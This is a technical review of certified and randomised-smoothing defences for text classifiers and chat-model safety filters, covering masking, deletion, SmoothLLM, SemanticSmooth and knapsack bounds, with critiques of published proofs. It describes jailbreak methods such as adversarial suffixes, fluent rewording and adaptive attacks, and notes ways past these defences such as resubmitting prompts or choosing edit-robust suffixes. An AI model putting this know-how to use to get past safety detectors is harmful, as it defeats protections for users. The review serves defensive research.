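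| Altered words | Chance that none is visible | Vote needed with β = 1 | Vote needed with β set to the vote share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.900 | 0.600 | 0.556 |
| 3 | 0.724 | 0.776 | 0.691 |
| 5 | 0.577 | 0.923 | 0.867 |
| 6 | 0.513 | 0.987 | 0.975 |
| 7 | 0.454 | impossible | impossible |

The average β equals the vote share for every classifier, so the close match between them isn't evidence that the substitution is safe. Every copy shows the same number of words, so a randomly chosen set of altered words has the same chance of overlapping the visible words in any copy. Averaging over all such sets therefore gives every copy equal weight, which produces the ordinary vote share and gives no information about the worst set.

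A certificate that uses the average can be false. Suppose a 50-word review contains five strongly positive words. The base classifier labels a copy positive whenever at least one of these words is visible, which happens in 42.3% of copies. It also labels 83% of the other copies positive, so the total vote for positive is 90%. With β set to 0.9, the test gives 0.9 − 0.9 × 0.423 = 0.519 and certifies the review against any five changes.

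But β is 1 for those five words. If the attacker finds replacements that make the classifier label as negative every copy that shows any of them, the positive vote falls to 47.7% and the smoothed classifier changes its answer. Collecting more votes wouldn't help, because the defender is estimating the wrong quantity.

Setting β to 1 keeps the guarantee valid. A defender who wants a tighter bound could compute an upper confidence limit on β that holds simultaneously for all possible sets of altered words. A 50-word text has about 2.1 million sets of five words, so this would be laborious but not unreasonable.

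#### The published certificates

Zeng and colleagues report the median number of words that an attacker can change without affecting a correct answer. With RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, as the base classifier, the best medians were five words on AG News, which contains short news items sorted by topic, and two on SST-2, which contains sentences from film reviews. They used 5,000 masked copies for each certificate and an error rate of 5%.

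Apart from the problem with β, these medians may be one word too high. The printed algorithm raises the number of altered words until the test fails, then returns the number at which it failed, when it should return the last number that passed. On SST-2, the published median is one word even when only 20% of the words are masked. A single altered word would then be visible in about 80% of copies, so the test as they ran it couldn't pass.

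An independent rerun fits this explanation. *CERT-ED* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2024) tested RanMASK on AG News and got medians of 2, 4 and 4 words with 80%, 90% and 95% of words masked, compared with the 3, 5 and 5 that Zeng and colleagues had reported. Differences in training might explain some of the gap, but four words on AG News and one on SST-2 seem safer readings of the published results. Even those figures would need recalculating with a valid β.

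#### Why attack tests can suggest the wrong masking rate

Zeng and colleagues found that choosing the masking rate by how well it resists attacks can be misleading. On AG News, with BERT as the base classifier, 68.6% of texts kept their correct label under TextFooler when 5% of words were masked, compared with 51.9% when 90% were masked. But masking 5% of the words gives essentially no certificate.

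This happens because TextFooler changes one word at a time and uses changes in the model's scores to guide its search. With light masking, almost all the copies are alike and produce votes for the same label, so small changes to the text don't change the vote count, and the attack can't tell which ones are helping. When Zeng and colleagues averaged the base classifier's scores instead of counting votes, accuracy under attack fell to 13.2% with 5% masking, but only to 47.3% with 90% masking.

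The same effect makes it hard to compare masking with synonym replacement. With vote counting, SAFER classified 63.4% of texts correctly under BERT-Attack and RanMASK classified 46.3%. With averaged scores, RanMASK did better, at 38.3% to SAFER's 29.0%. Zeng and colleagues recommend averaged scores for testing a defence and votes for deploying one. Votes make this type of attack harder, but an attacker can overcome much of that difficulty by changing several words at once.

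For SST-2, they also tried using a language model to choose which words to mask, so that words that looked out of place were more likely to be hidden. Accuracy under TextFooler rose from 12.9% to 23.4%. But the certificate doesn't apply to this version. Its proof assumes that the program picks masks the same way for the original and the attacked text, and here the attacker's words affect the choice.

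### Deleting words

Masking protects against an attacker who replaces words, but not one who adds or removes them, because its bound compares the original and altered texts position by position and so requires them to have the same length. Huang and colleagues point out that inserting a single word puts a text outside the guarantee. Attack programs that insert words already exist.

CERT-ED deletes words instead of masking them. For each copy of the text, it deletes each word independently with a fixed probability p, such as 90%, and closes up the gaps. The certified radius is an edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into the other.

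Insertions are manageable because the program closes up the gaps left by deleted words. If the attacker inserts a word and the program deletes it, the remaining copy is one that the original text could have produced. Masking would instead leave an extra mask token. If the attacker deletes a word, the altered text's copies match those the program would produce by deleting the same word from the original. If the attacker substitutes a word, the copies match when the program deletes the old word from the original and the new word from the altered text.

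Substitutions turn out to be the worst case. With r of them, the program deletes all the substituted words with probability p^r. The leading label can therefore lose at most 1 − p^r of the vote, and the runner-up can gain at most the same amount. The certified radius is the largest whole number r for which

p^r > 1 − gap/2

where the gap is the lower confidence bound on the leading label's share minus the upper confidence bound on the runner-up's. If p is 0.9 and the gap is 0.8, the radius is 4, because 0.9⁴ is 0.656 and 0.9⁵ is 0.590, just below the required 0.6. If the attacker could only insert and delete, so that replacing a word cost two edits, the radius would be 5.

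The deletion rate limits the radius whatever the classifier does. Even a unanimous vote can certify at most 3 edits with 80% deletion, 6 with 90% and 13 with 95%.

Huang and colleagues tested both methods with RoBERTa on five datasets, using 4,000 copies per certificate. The datasets covered news topics, film reviews, spam (SpamAssassin), and unreliable or satirical news (LUN and SatNews).

| Dataset | Average length in words | Share of words removed or masked | Median radius, masking | Median radius, deletion |
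|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 38 | 80% | 2 | 2 |
| IMDB | 231 | 90% | 2 | 2 |
| SpamAssassin | 228 | 90% | 6 | 6 |
| LUN | 270 | 90% | 6 | 6 |
| SatNews | 385 | 95% | 7 | 8 |

A masking radius of 6 covers six changed words in a text of fixed length, while a deletion radius of 6 also covers insertions and removals, so the two radii can't be compared directly. Huang and colleagues instead count how many different texts each certificate covers. On SatNews, they found that deletion certified sets up to 10 billion times larger than masking did at the same accuracy. Many of those texts are meaningless and attackers would have no reason to send them, so the count is a poor measure of practical protection. The wider range of edits covered is a better reason to prefer deletion.

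Both radii are small for long texts. A median radius of 2 doesn't cover the roughly 13 words that TextFooler changes in an average IMDB review. Deletion still helped when Huang and colleagues ran the attack, with CERT-ED classifying 54.0% of reviews correctly, compared with 8.0% for the undefended model and 53.0% for masking. SAFER's guarantee can cover changes to every word in a review, but only if the replacements come from its table.

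In direct attacks, CERT-ED did better than RanMASK against every attack that substituted words or altered characters. Results were mixed against attacks that also inserted words. On AG News, the CLARE attack left 67.9% of texts correctly classified with CERT-ED and 77.3% with RanMASK. Huang and colleagues attribute this to their time limit of ten minutes per attack. CERT-ED runs about three times faster because deletion shortens the copies, so CLARE made an average of 8,891 queries against it and 4,253 against RanMASK. The comparison would have been fairer with an equal number of queries.

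Masking can still be the better choice for short texts. It preserves the length of the text and the positions of the remaining words, which may help the base classifier. On AG News, the shortest of the five datasets, masking outperformed deletion when 90% or more of the words were masked or deleted.

### Different noise for each kind of edit

In Text-CRS, Zhang and colleagues return to embeddings but choose the noise to suit the type of attack. They represent a text as an ordered list of embeddings, so each of four word-level attacks changes the embeddings, their order or both. They derive a separate certified radius for each attack.

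- **Substitution:** the program replaces words with synonyms, using a staircase-shaped distribution that makes closer synonyms more likely. Zhang and colleagues criticise SAFER for giving every synonym the same probability, which they consider unrealistic and a cause of lower certified accuracy.
- **Reordering:** it shuffles word positions, with all rearrangements equally likely.
- **Insertion:** it adds Gaussian noise to the embeddings, since an inserted word could be almost anything.
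- **Deletion:** it sets the embeddings of randomly chosen words to zero.

They tested the method on AG News, Amazon and IMDB with BERT and an older type of network, and reported an average certified accuracy of 81.7%. They also stated that the certificate for insertion can be used for the other three operations.

Huang and colleagues argue that Text-CRS certifies only limited operations of a single type, and therefore covers only some of the texts within a given edit distance. They calculate that its radius for a guarantee against any edit is zero for every text longer than two words, so they left it out of their experiments.

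Both groups can be right, because they certify different things. A radius in embedding space can cover the insertion of a word whose embedding is close enough, but not of an arbitrary word, so anyone using Text-CRS has to work out which words fall within its radius. If the threat is a small number of unrestricted edits, the deletion guarantee is easier to interpret.

### Rewording copies for a large language model

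Heavy masking and deletion work best when the builder can train the base classifier on damaged text, which isn't possible with a closed commercial model. *CluCERT*, published by the AAAI in 2026, tries to keep the edited copies readable so that it can use such a model without further training.

The procedure has four stages:

1. A language model ranks the words of the input by importance, and the program keeps only a fixed number of the most important ones. This is called the refine step.
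2. The program picks random positions in the shortened text and replaces the words there with similar ones, mostly from WordNet, a large dictionary of related words.
3. It computes a vector for each altered copy, groups similar copies into clusters and discards all but the largest cluster.
4. The language model labels the remaining copies, and the program takes a vote and computes a radius with a formula like RanMASK's.

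The tests used 2,000 examples from each dataset, 1,000 copies of each example and ChatGPT-3.5 as the base classifier. Besides AG News and SST-2, they included GSM8K, a set of maths word problems. One of the comparison methods was SelfDenoise, which masks words and asks a language model to fill them in. All the methods used the same refine step.

| Average radius in words | SST-2 | AG News | GSM8K |
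|---|---|---|---|
| RanMASK | 1.24 | 2.78 | 0.80 |
| SelfDenoise | 1.38 | 3.08 | 0.92 |
| CluCERT without clustering | 1.51 | 3.38 | 1.05 |
| CluCERT | 1.58 | 3.51 | 1.16 |

Generating the copies was about 6.8 times faster than with SelfDenoise, because looking up a synonym takes much less computation than calling a language model. In the paper's tests on Vicuna, an open chat model, an attack called TextBugger succeeded 29.8% of the time on AG News, compared with 34.4% against SelfDenoise and 47.1% against RanMASK.

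The radii are hard to accept as guarantees. The proof defines the factor γ in the formula as a worst case over altered words, but the paper then replaces γ with the vote share by assuming that the model's answer is roughly independent of whether an altered word is visible. An attacker who targets the most influential words breaks this assumption. The same substitution can produce false certificates with RanMASK.

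Replacing hidden words with synonyms creates a further problem, because the proof treats a copy as unaffected by the attack whenever the program has replaced all the altered words. That's true of masking, since every mask token is the same. But synonyms depend on the word being replaced, so the attacker's word may lead to different replacements from the original word's. SAFER accounts for this by measuring the overlap between the two words' synonym lists, while CluCERT's bound has no corresponding term.

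The clustering step also means that the program counts only the votes from the largest cluster, whereas the basic bound applies to all the random copies. An attack could change which cluster is largest. The theorem that clustering enlarges the radius assumes that it raises the winner's share of the votes and lowers all the others. Clustering slightly enlarged the computed radius in the experiments, but the larger radius isn't necessarily valid.

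Finally, the radius applies to the shortened text, but an attacker edits the full text, where one change might alter the ranking of words and therefore which words the refine step keeps. CluCERT's lower attack success rates are still useful empirical evidence, since they don't depend on any of these proofs. It would be reasonable to treat the method as a promising empirical defence until someone repairs the certificate.

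### Search rankings and backdoors

The same random edits can protect outputs other than labels. *RobustMask* (2025) applies masking to models that rank documents for a search query, where an attacker edits a document to change its position. The method makes many masked copies of the document and builds a smoothed ranking model from the results. As in classification, it relies on most copies containing few or none of the attacker's words.

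Fuzzed Randomized Smoothing defends against backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that someone plants in a model during training and later activates with a trigger in the text. It randomly changes both the model's parameters and its input. To choose where to edit the text, it first searches for the segments where a trigger would have the most effect, then concentrates the random edits there.

### Matching the edit to the attacker

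The entries for masking assume that the builder sets β to 1 or computes a valid upper limit for it.

| Random edit | Attacker covered | Attacker not covered | What the defender needs to know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synonym replacement (Ye and colleagues) | Swaps words for listed synonyms, possibly throughout the text | Uses unlisted synonyms, misspells, inserts or deletes words | The attacker's synonym table |
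| Masking (Zeng and colleagues) | Replaces or misspells a few words in any way | Inserts or deletes words, or changes too many | The largest number of words the attacker will change |
| Deletion (Huang and colleagues) | Makes a few insertions, deletions and substitutions in any mixture | Rewrites the text or makes too many edits | The largest number of edits the attacker will make |
| Noise for each operation (Zhang and colleagues) | Substitutes, reorders, inserts or deletes words within the radius for that operation | Makes arbitrary edits that fall outside the radius | The kind of edit, and which words fall within the radius |
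| Synonym replacement with clustering (*CluCERT*) | Intended for a few word swaps, but without a sound guarantee | Changes which words the refine step keeps, or makes other edits | Which words are important, and suitable replacements for them |

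## Applying smoothing to a chat model

A review classifier picks its label from a short list, so a program can count votes. A chat model returns text, and a hundred altered copies of one prompt may produce a hundred different replies. The builder therefore has to give each reply a label, such as harmful or harmless, before taking a vote. Seferis and colleagues describe this as attaching a classification task to the model's output. The labels could also be the commands a service robot can carry out.

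### Choosing the question

The question determines what the guarantee covers. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Towards the Worst-Case Robustness of Large Language Models*, compare three possibilities.

One way to apply smoothing to a chat model is to certify a safety detector, a model that reads the prompt and scores how harmful it is. The system refuses whenever the average score over altered copies of the prompt exceeds a threshold. The guarantee is that a harmful prompt's average score stays above the threshold after any permitted change. This doesn't cover the chat model's reply, so it offers protection only if the system refuses every prompt the detector flags. It also doesn't cover harmful requests that the detector misses in their original wording.

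Another approach is to certify the first word of the reply. Many attacks try to make the model begin with "sure", since a reply that begins by agreeing usually goes on to comply. If the probability of "sure" is below 1/V, where V is the number of tokens in the model's vocabulary, "sure" can't be the most likely first word, because the most likely one always has a probability of at least 1/V. This standard is demanding, since with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens the builder has to prove that the model avoids "sure" with a probability above 0.99999. The guarantee doesn't cover attacks that aim for a different opening word.

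The third option is to have a judge label each reply as safe or unsafe, which is closest to what most builders want. The certificate is then a minimum probability that the reply is safe. A minimum of 0.6 would still allow unsafe replies up to 40% of the time, and any mistakes by the judge carry over into the guarantee. Chen and colleagues doubt that current methods can give a useful bound for judged replies, and they certify only detectors.

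### SmoothLLM

In *SmoothLLM*, Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023) do vote on judged replies, but their guarantee depends on an assumption about the attack. They had noticed that suffix attacks, which append a string of characters to a harmful request, are fragile. On Vicuna and Llama 2, two open chat models, some kinds of random edit to 10% of a suffix's characters brought its success rate below 1%.

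The defence has three steps:

1. **Perturb.** The program makes N copies of the prompt and alters a fixed percentage of the characters in each. It can insert random characters, replace scattered ones or replace a single unbroken run. It alters the whole prompt, since it doesn't know whether there is a suffix or where one would start.
2. **Judge.** The chat model answers every copy, and a judge decides whether each reply is a jailbreak. The judge can be a simple search for certain phrases, a trained classifier or another language model.
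3. **Vote.** If more than half of the replies are jailbreaks, the program returns one of them at random. Otherwise it returns one of the others. A tie therefore counts in the defender's favour.

The defence can return a reply that the judge has labelled a jailbreak. If the judge only checks for the wording of a refusal, it also labels normal answers to harmless questions as jailbreaks, so refusing instead would block ordinary users. A builder with a reliable judge could refuse in these cases.

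SmoothLLM needs no retraining and no access to the model's parameters, so it works with closed commercial models. Robey and colleagues tested it against four attacks and reported that it kept the success rates of two of them near zero. They also found that a single extra query could reduce an attack's success rate by a factor of up to 20, whereas certifying an image takes thousands of queries.

#### The chance that the vote succeeds

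Let s be the probability that one altered copy disarms the attack, so that the model's reply is harmless. The program alters each copy independently, so counting harmless replies is like counting heads from a biased coin. Robey and colleagues call the chance that the vote succeeds the defence success probability:

DSP = the sum of C(N, t) × s^t × (1 − s)^(N − t), for t from N/2 (rounded up) to N

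As before, C(N, t) is the number of ways to choose t items from N. With N = 10, the vote succeeds if at least five copies disarm the attack. The probability of this is 0.994 when s = 0.8 and 0.834 when s = 0.6.

| Chance that one copy disarms the attack (s) | Vote of 10 copies succeeds | Vote of 100 copies succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.994 | above 0.999 |
| 0.6 | 0.834 | 0.983 |
| 0.5 | 0.623 | 0.540 |
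| 0.4 | 0.367 | 0.027 |

Voting amplifies whichever outcome is more common. If an attack survives in most of the altered copies, extra copies make the defence worse.

The probability applies to a single submission, and an attacker can usually submit the same prompt again. If the program draws new random edits each time and the vote succeeds with probability 0.994, an attacker who tries 100 times has about a 47% chance of getting through at least once. At 0.834, ten tries give about an 84% chance. Within a certified radius, by contrast, repeated tries help the attacker only if one of them draws an unlucky sample of votes.

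#### The assumption about k characters

To calculate s, Robey and colleagues assume that the suffix is k-unstable, which means that it fails if at least k of its characters have changed and works otherwise. Then s is the chance that at least k of the random edits land in the suffix. For a prompt of m characters with a suffix of L characters, of which the program replaces M characters at random, it is

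s = the sum of C(L, i) × C(m − L, M − i) / C(m, M), for i from k to the smaller of M and L

Each term is the probability that exactly i of the M replacements fall inside the suffix. Anyone implementing this should check the first factor, because *SmoothLLM* gives it as C(M, i) in its main statement, and the terms would not be probabilities with that factor.

For example, if a 240-character prompt includes a 100-character suffix and 24 of the prompt's characters are replaced at random, ten of the replacements fall in the suffix on average. If six changes to the suffix are enough to make the attack fail, s is 0.978. The true figure is slightly lower because a random replacement is sometimes the same as the original character.

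#### When the attack may survive

In *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, Kumarappan and Mehrotra (November 2025) tested this assumption. They started from 500 harmful requests, generated attacks on the 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 and Vicuna, and measured how often the attacks still worked as more characters changed. The success rate fell roughly exponentially and levelled off above zero, rather than dropping to zero at a particular k. They call the original assumption "overly conservative", but it overstates the protection because it treats attacks that survive as failures.

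They replace it with a weaker assumption, called (k, ε)-instability. After k or more characters of the suffix have changed, the attack still works with a probability of at most ε. (This ε is a probability and has nothing to do with the Gaussian noise in the image theorem.) The chance that one copy disarms the attack is then at least

(1 − ε) × the value of s under the original assumption

Suppose that 80% of copies change at least k characters of the suffix. Under the original assumption, s is 0.8 and ten copies give a defence probability of 0.994. If the attack still works in a quarter of those copies, then ε is 0.25, s is only guaranteed to be at least 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.6, and the guaranteed defence probability falls to 0.834. The chance of failure could therefore rise from about 0.6% to as much as 16.6%.

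Kumarappan and Mehrotra work through a case in which an organisation wants a defence probability of 95% for Llama 2 against a suffix attack and accepts an ε of 0.05. They fit a curve to the measured success rates:

success rate after k changes ≈ 0.292 × e^(−0.376k) + 0.013

The curve drops below 0.05 at k = 5.49, so they set k to 6. For the 240-character prompt above, s is then at least 0.95 × 0.978 = 0.929. They recommend ten copies, but by their formula two would give the defender a 99.5% chance of success, because a tie counts as a success.

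That figure is too optimistic to rely on, because ε is defined for a single suffix but the curve averages over many. Suppose that 5% of suffixes survive every random edit and the other 95% always fail. The average survival rate is 5%, so with ten copies the formula predicts that about three attacks in a million will succeed. In fact 5% will succeed however many copies the defender makes, because those suffixes still work in every copy. The fitted curve levels off at 1.3%, as it would if a few suffixes survived almost every edit, although errors by the judge could have the same effect. A builder should therefore estimate survival separately for each attack prompt and examine the ones that survive most often.

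The estimate also applies only to attacks like those in the sample. Kumarappan and Mehrotra assume an attacker who doesn't adapt to the defence. An attacker who knows about the random edits has good reason to look for a suffix that still works after them.

### Attacks that reword the request

*SmoothLLM*'s assumption that attacks are fragile suits those that rely on an odd-looking string. Such strings are easy to recognise. Alon and Kamfonas found that nearly 90% of those from one well-known suffix attack had a perplexity above 1,000, meaning that a language model assigns them very low probability. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026), an audit of defences that process the prompt, says that certified defences are possible only because attack strings are fragile. SmoothLLM's guarantee does depend on fragility, but a certificate like those for masking or deletion holds even if the attack isn't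 fragile.

An attacker can also reword the request in fluent prose, such as by giving it an innocent-sounding purpose. Changing a few letters doesn't stop this attack, because the prompt's meaning is still clear.

Ji, Hou and colleagues, in *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing*, therefore reword each copy while trying to keep its meaning. Their method, SemanticSmooth, combines the chat model's responses to the reworded copies. They hope that a paraphrase or summary will drop the attacker's careful phrasing but keep the underlying request, which the model can then recognise and refuse. The method has no certificate, because the proof for masking depends on knowing how often the original and attacked prompts produce identical copies, and nobody has a formula for how often a language model will rewrite two different prompts in the same way.

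#### Disrupting and then repairing the prompt

*Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (Lin, Niu and colleagues, 2026) combines the two approaches. The system randomly changes characters or words in each copy of the question, then repairs the copy with one of seven operations in the style of SemanticSmooth, such as correcting the spelling, translating, summarising or paraphrasing. The chat model answers the repaired copies, and a judge records which replies are refusals. If more than half of the replies accept the request, the system returns the model's answer to the original question; otherwise, it returns one of the refusals.

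The method repairs the damaged prompt because chat models see little garbled text in training and may respond to it unpredictably. The repair could in principle restore the attack along with the spelling. Lin and colleagues argue that this is unlikely because the damage affects a few words while the repair rephrases the entire prompt. On Vicuna, the suffix attack succeeded 7.2% of the time when the prompt was only damaged and never when it was also repaired.

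The tests covered GPT-3.5-turbo and the 7-billion-parameter versions of Vicuna, Llama 2 and Qwen2.5. The table gives attack success rates for the weakest and strongest of these cases under a rewording attack, and for Vicuna under the suffix attack. "Adapted" means the attacker ran the rewording attack directly against the defended model.

| Defence | Vicuna, suffix | Vicuna, rewording | Vicuna, rewording, adapted | Llama 2, rewording | Llama 2, rewording, adapted |
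|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.2% | 98% | – | 12% | – |
| SmoothLLM | 8.6% | 52% | 60% | 6% | 8% |
| SemanticSmooth | 2.2% | 22% | 28% | 4% | 4% |
| Disrupt and repair | 0% | 20% | 22% | 2% | 2% |

In the last two rows, a small trained network picks the rewriting operation for each prompt. Picking at random was clearly worse, with disrupt-and-repair letting through 36% of the rewording attacks on Vicuna. On GPT-3.5-turbo, the adapted attack succeeded 16% of the time against the trained version, compared with 40% against SmoothLLM. A stronger attack that combines several strategies still succeeded 38% of the time against Vicuna.

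SmoothLLM's guarantee depends heavily on the type of attack. The defence stopped most of the suffix attacks on Vicuna but only about half of the rewording attacks.

The guarantee in the title is conditional too. Lin and colleagues prove that the vote succeeds with a probability of at least 1 − ε if each altered copy gets a refusal with a probability of at least

1/2 + √(ln(1/ε) / 2N)

Here ε is the permitted chance that the vote fails. For ten copies and a 95% guarantee, the required refusal rate is 0.887. The paper describes the bound as tight, but the exact binomial formula gives the same guarantee at a refusal rate of about 0.70. The more serious limitation is that the proof does not show that a new attack will meet either condition.

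They also derive how much of the prompt the program has to damage, assuming that the refusal rate rises by at least a fixed amount for each additional percentage point of damage. They call this amount a Lipschitz constant, but a Lipschitz constant sets a maximum rate of change and the derivation requires a minimum, so this is a further assumption about the attack.

The method works with only two copies. The suffix attack on Llama 2 succeeds 49.4% of the time without a defence, and two copies reduced this to between 0.5% and 1.0%, depending on the type of damage. One copy took 0.7 seconds, two took 1.6 seconds and ten took 7.7 seconds.

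### Certificates that assume nothing about the attack

A guarantee that depends on how current attacks behave may fail against a better attack. Chen and colleagues demonstrated this danger with an improved suffix attack that uses full access to the model. It left four non-randomised defences, including a perplexity filter, with robustness of 0% to 2% on three open models. Randomised defences were much more robust, but Chen and colleagues attribute this partly to noise making the attack's search harder.

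They therefore look for a bound that holds for every attack that changes at most d tokens. Their method works for any kind of random edit and treats the worst case as a knapsack problem, which is to choose items of different weights and values so that a bag of fixed capacity holds the greatest total value.

Each possible altered copy of the prompt is an item. Its weight is the probability that the program produces it from the original prompt, and its value is the probability that the program produces it from the attacked prompt. By sampling, the defender learns the total weight of the copies that the detector flags as harmful, but not how the detector treats every copy. The worst detector consistent with this information flags copies with that total weight and the smallest possible total value.

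Suppose there are only four possible copies.

| Copy | Probability from the original prompt (weight) | Probability from the attacked prompt (value) | Value divided by weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.3 | 1.5 |
| D | 0.1 | 0.2 | 2.0 |

If the detector flags 80% of the copies made from the original prompt, the bag has a capacity of 0.8. In the worst case, it holds the items with the lowest ratio of value to weight. A and B use 0.7 of the capacity, and half of C uses the remaining 0.1. Their total value is 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.15 = 0.65, so any detector that flags 80% of the copies from the original prompt must flag at least 65% of those from the attacked one. This is above a threshold of one half, so the prompt gets a certificate.

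If the detector flags only 60% of the original's copies, the bag holds A and two thirds of B. The worst case is then 0.4, so there is no certificate.

Taking half of C means the detector gives this copy a score of 0.5. Many detectors output only yes or no, so they can't split an item. With whole items, A, B and D are the only combination in this example that weighs exactly 0.8, so the bound rises from 0.65 to 0.70. Whole-item problems are harder to solve, but Chen and colleagues give an algorithm for them.

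This applies the reasoning of the Gaussian proof to separate items, and Chen and colleagues show that the two methods give identical bounds for Gaussian noise.

#### From four copies to a real prompt

A real prompt has far too many possible copies to list, but copies with the same ratio are interchangeable, so the program can treat them as a group. Masking produces only two groups. Copies that hide all d changed tokens have a ratio of 1, and copies of the original that show any of those positions have a ratio of 0.

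If the program masks each token independently with probability p, it hides all d changed tokens with probability p^d. The knapsack method then gives the worst-case masking bound. If the share of flagged copies is pA for the original prompt, it is guaranteed to be at least pA − (1 − p^d) for the changed prompt. The calculation is the same for every choice of d replacement tokens, so it also covers attacks that nobody has invented yet.

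Replacing tokens at random from the whole vocabulary certifies at least as much as masking for the same p and the same vote. A random replacement can be the attacker's token, so the original and attacked prompts have more possible copies in common. With a large vocabulary this rarely happens, so the two methods give almost the same bound.

#### The GPT-4o result

Chen and colleagues certified detectors on AdvBench, a set of short harmful requests. With GPT-4o as the detector and 10% of the tokens randomly replaced, the average certified radius was 2.02 tokens, counting changes anywhere in the request. The average was 1.54 for Llama-3-8B and 1.02 for Vicuna.

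A radius of two tokens is larger than it sounds, because changing a single token can turn a request about a weapon into one about a cake. Chen and colleagues estimate that even a human judge would have an average radius of 2.12 on these requests. On longer requests, the certified radius is well below the human one.

For suffixes, the researchers append 50 filler tokens to the request, so that an attacker's suffix replaces filler and the prompt stays the same length. The program adds noise only to the end of the prompt. When it randomly replaced 25% of the tokens in that part, the average certified suffix was 6.41 tokens long. The average rose to 11.47 tokens with 50% replacement and fell to 3.72 with 10%. The abstract attributes the 6.41 figure to GPT-4o, although the table of suffix results is for Llama-3-8B.

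Attackers typically use suffixes of about 20 tokens, but certifying against every suffix of that length would be undesirable because 20 tokens are enough to change what the user is asking for. If "do not answer this question" is added to a harmful request, a detector can reasonably classify the whole prompt as safe. A detector that checks only the beginning of each prompt has an unlimited certified suffix length, but it also ignores whatever honest users write at the end. A useful guarantee for long suffixes would have to distinguish those that change the request from those that only disguise it, which a token count can't do.

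These radii also depend on a very low threshold for flagging a prompt as harmful. In the masking formula, even if every copy looks harmful before an attack, only a share of p^d is guaranteed to look harmful after d changes. When p is 0.1, that is 10% after one change and 1% after two. Masking with this p gave GPT-4o an average radius of 2.00, which is possible only if the threshold is 1% or lower. For a six-token suffix and a p of 0.25, the guaranteed share is about 0.02%.

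Such a threshold is conceivable because the detectors raised no false alarms on several sets of normal requests, so even one flagged copy is a warning. But in the worst case, a system using it needs about 300 copies to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one flagged after two changes, and about 12,000 for the six-token suffix. Anyone who assumes that a "certified radius of 2" describes a majority vote over ten copies will expect far more protection than the proof provides.

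The same limit makes it hard to certify judged replies. A proof that 1% of replies will be safe doesn't help a developer who wants nearly all of them to be safe.

### Hiding part of the user's message

*Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) applies masking to chat prompts, which contain the developer's instructions and formatting as well as the user's message. Its method, called stratified ablation, hides random tokens in the user's message and always keeps the developer's part. It stops the model from attending to the hidden tokens instead of deleting or replacing them, because deletion would shift the positions of the other tokens and most chat models were never trained with a mask token.

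Chat models perform badly when much of a message is missing. The second component, noise-augmented alignment tuning, trains the model on messages with random gaps so that it learns to recognise a harmful request from fragments. This should widen the majority in the vote.

The attacker has full access to the model and may change up to R tokens of the user's message, but can't change the developer's part. The paper lists insertions and deletions among the permitted changes, but its proof, like RanMASK's, covers only replacements.

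All tests used Llama-3-8B, with 100,000 altered copies per certificate. With 70% of the user's tokens visible, the success rate of a gradient-guided suffix attack fell from 84.2% to 1.2%, and the paper reports an average certified radius of 14.6 tokens.

The reduction in attack success is useful empirical evidence, but the certified radius can't be right. If the mask hides all the changed tokens with probability ρ, the gap in probability between the leading answer and its rival must exceed 2 − 2ρ, as in the certificate for deletion. The proof reaches this condition, but the theorem and the algorithm use 1 − 2ρ, which is much easier to satisfy. When 70% of tokens are visible, the mask hides a single changed token only 30% of the time. The gap would then have to exceed 1.4, but its maximum is 1, so the correct condition can't certify robustness to even one changed token.

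| Share of the user's tokens that stay visible | Published median radius | Largest radius that the proof allows |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 28 | 6 |
| 20% | 24 | 3 |
| 30% | 21 | 1 |
| 50% | 15 | 0 |
| 70% | 8 | 0 |

The last column assumes a unanimous vote, so actual radii would often be smaller. Even the mistaken condition can't produce a radius above 7 from 100,000 copies with 70% of tokens visible, so there must be another error in the calculation or the reporting. The text also misreports some of the paper's results. For example, it gives SmoothLLM's certified accuracy as 4.2%, but the table lists it as 62.1%, with 4.2 as the average radius.

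The training method may still be worth using with the correct condition. A model that can recognise harmful requests from 10% of their tokens could have a valid radius of several tokens, if the requests are long enough for that 10% to be informative.

### Combining token counts with distances

If the only limit on an attacker is the number of tokens changed, replacing "quick" with "fast" counts the same as replacing it with a meaningless string. *Certifying Robustness Large Language Models via Discrete-Continuous Randomized Smoothing*, listed on the website of the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, proposes a certificate that accounts for both the number of changed tokens and how far their embeddings move.

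The program selects a random subset of the tokens and adds Gaussian noise to their embeddings. The random selection limits how often a changed token is visible, as masking does, and the noise limits the effect of small changes to the embedding of a visible token. Like Chen and colleagues' suffix test, the method adds dummy tokens for a suffix to replace. The threat model allows any suffix that fits in this fixed space, so the guarantee doesn't cover longer ones.

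The abstract describes the method as a certificate for models that generate text, but it names no tested models and gives no radii, so the method cannot yet be compared with the GPT-4o detector. The finer measure should help most against small changes in meaning. An attacker who can use any token in the suffix can choose tokens with distant embeddings, and the noise may then add little to the protection that hiding tokens already provides.

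*Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations* (2026), also from ICML, combines discrete and continuous noise to certify safety filters that check a text and an image together, since each may be acceptable alone but harmful in combination. The attacker may change the text's tokens and the image's pixels at the same time. The certificate uses the same Neyman–Pearson reasoning as the Gaussian theorem and doesn't require knowledge of the filter's internal structure.

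### Which guarantees depend on the attack

A guarantee in the table is unconditional if it holds for any attack within the threat model, and conditional if it also requires the attack to behave in a certain way.

| Method | Type of guarantee | What has to be true | What the builder gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothLLM (Robey and colleagues) | Conditional | The attack fails once k characters of its suffix have changed | A probability that one vote succeeds |
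| (k, ε) certificate (Kumarappan and Mehrotra) | Conditional | After k changes, the attack survives with a probability of at most ε | A lower probability that one vote succeeds |
| Disrupt and repair (Lin and colleagues) | Conditional | Each altered copy gets a refusal often enough, about 89% of the time for ten copies and a 95% guarantee | A probability that one vote succeeds |
| SemanticSmooth (Ji and colleagues) | None | – | Lower attack success rates in tests |
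| Knapsack bound (Chen and colleagues) | Unconditional | The attacker changes no more than the certified number of tokens | A detector whose verdict stays the same, for about two changed tokens on average with GPT-4o |
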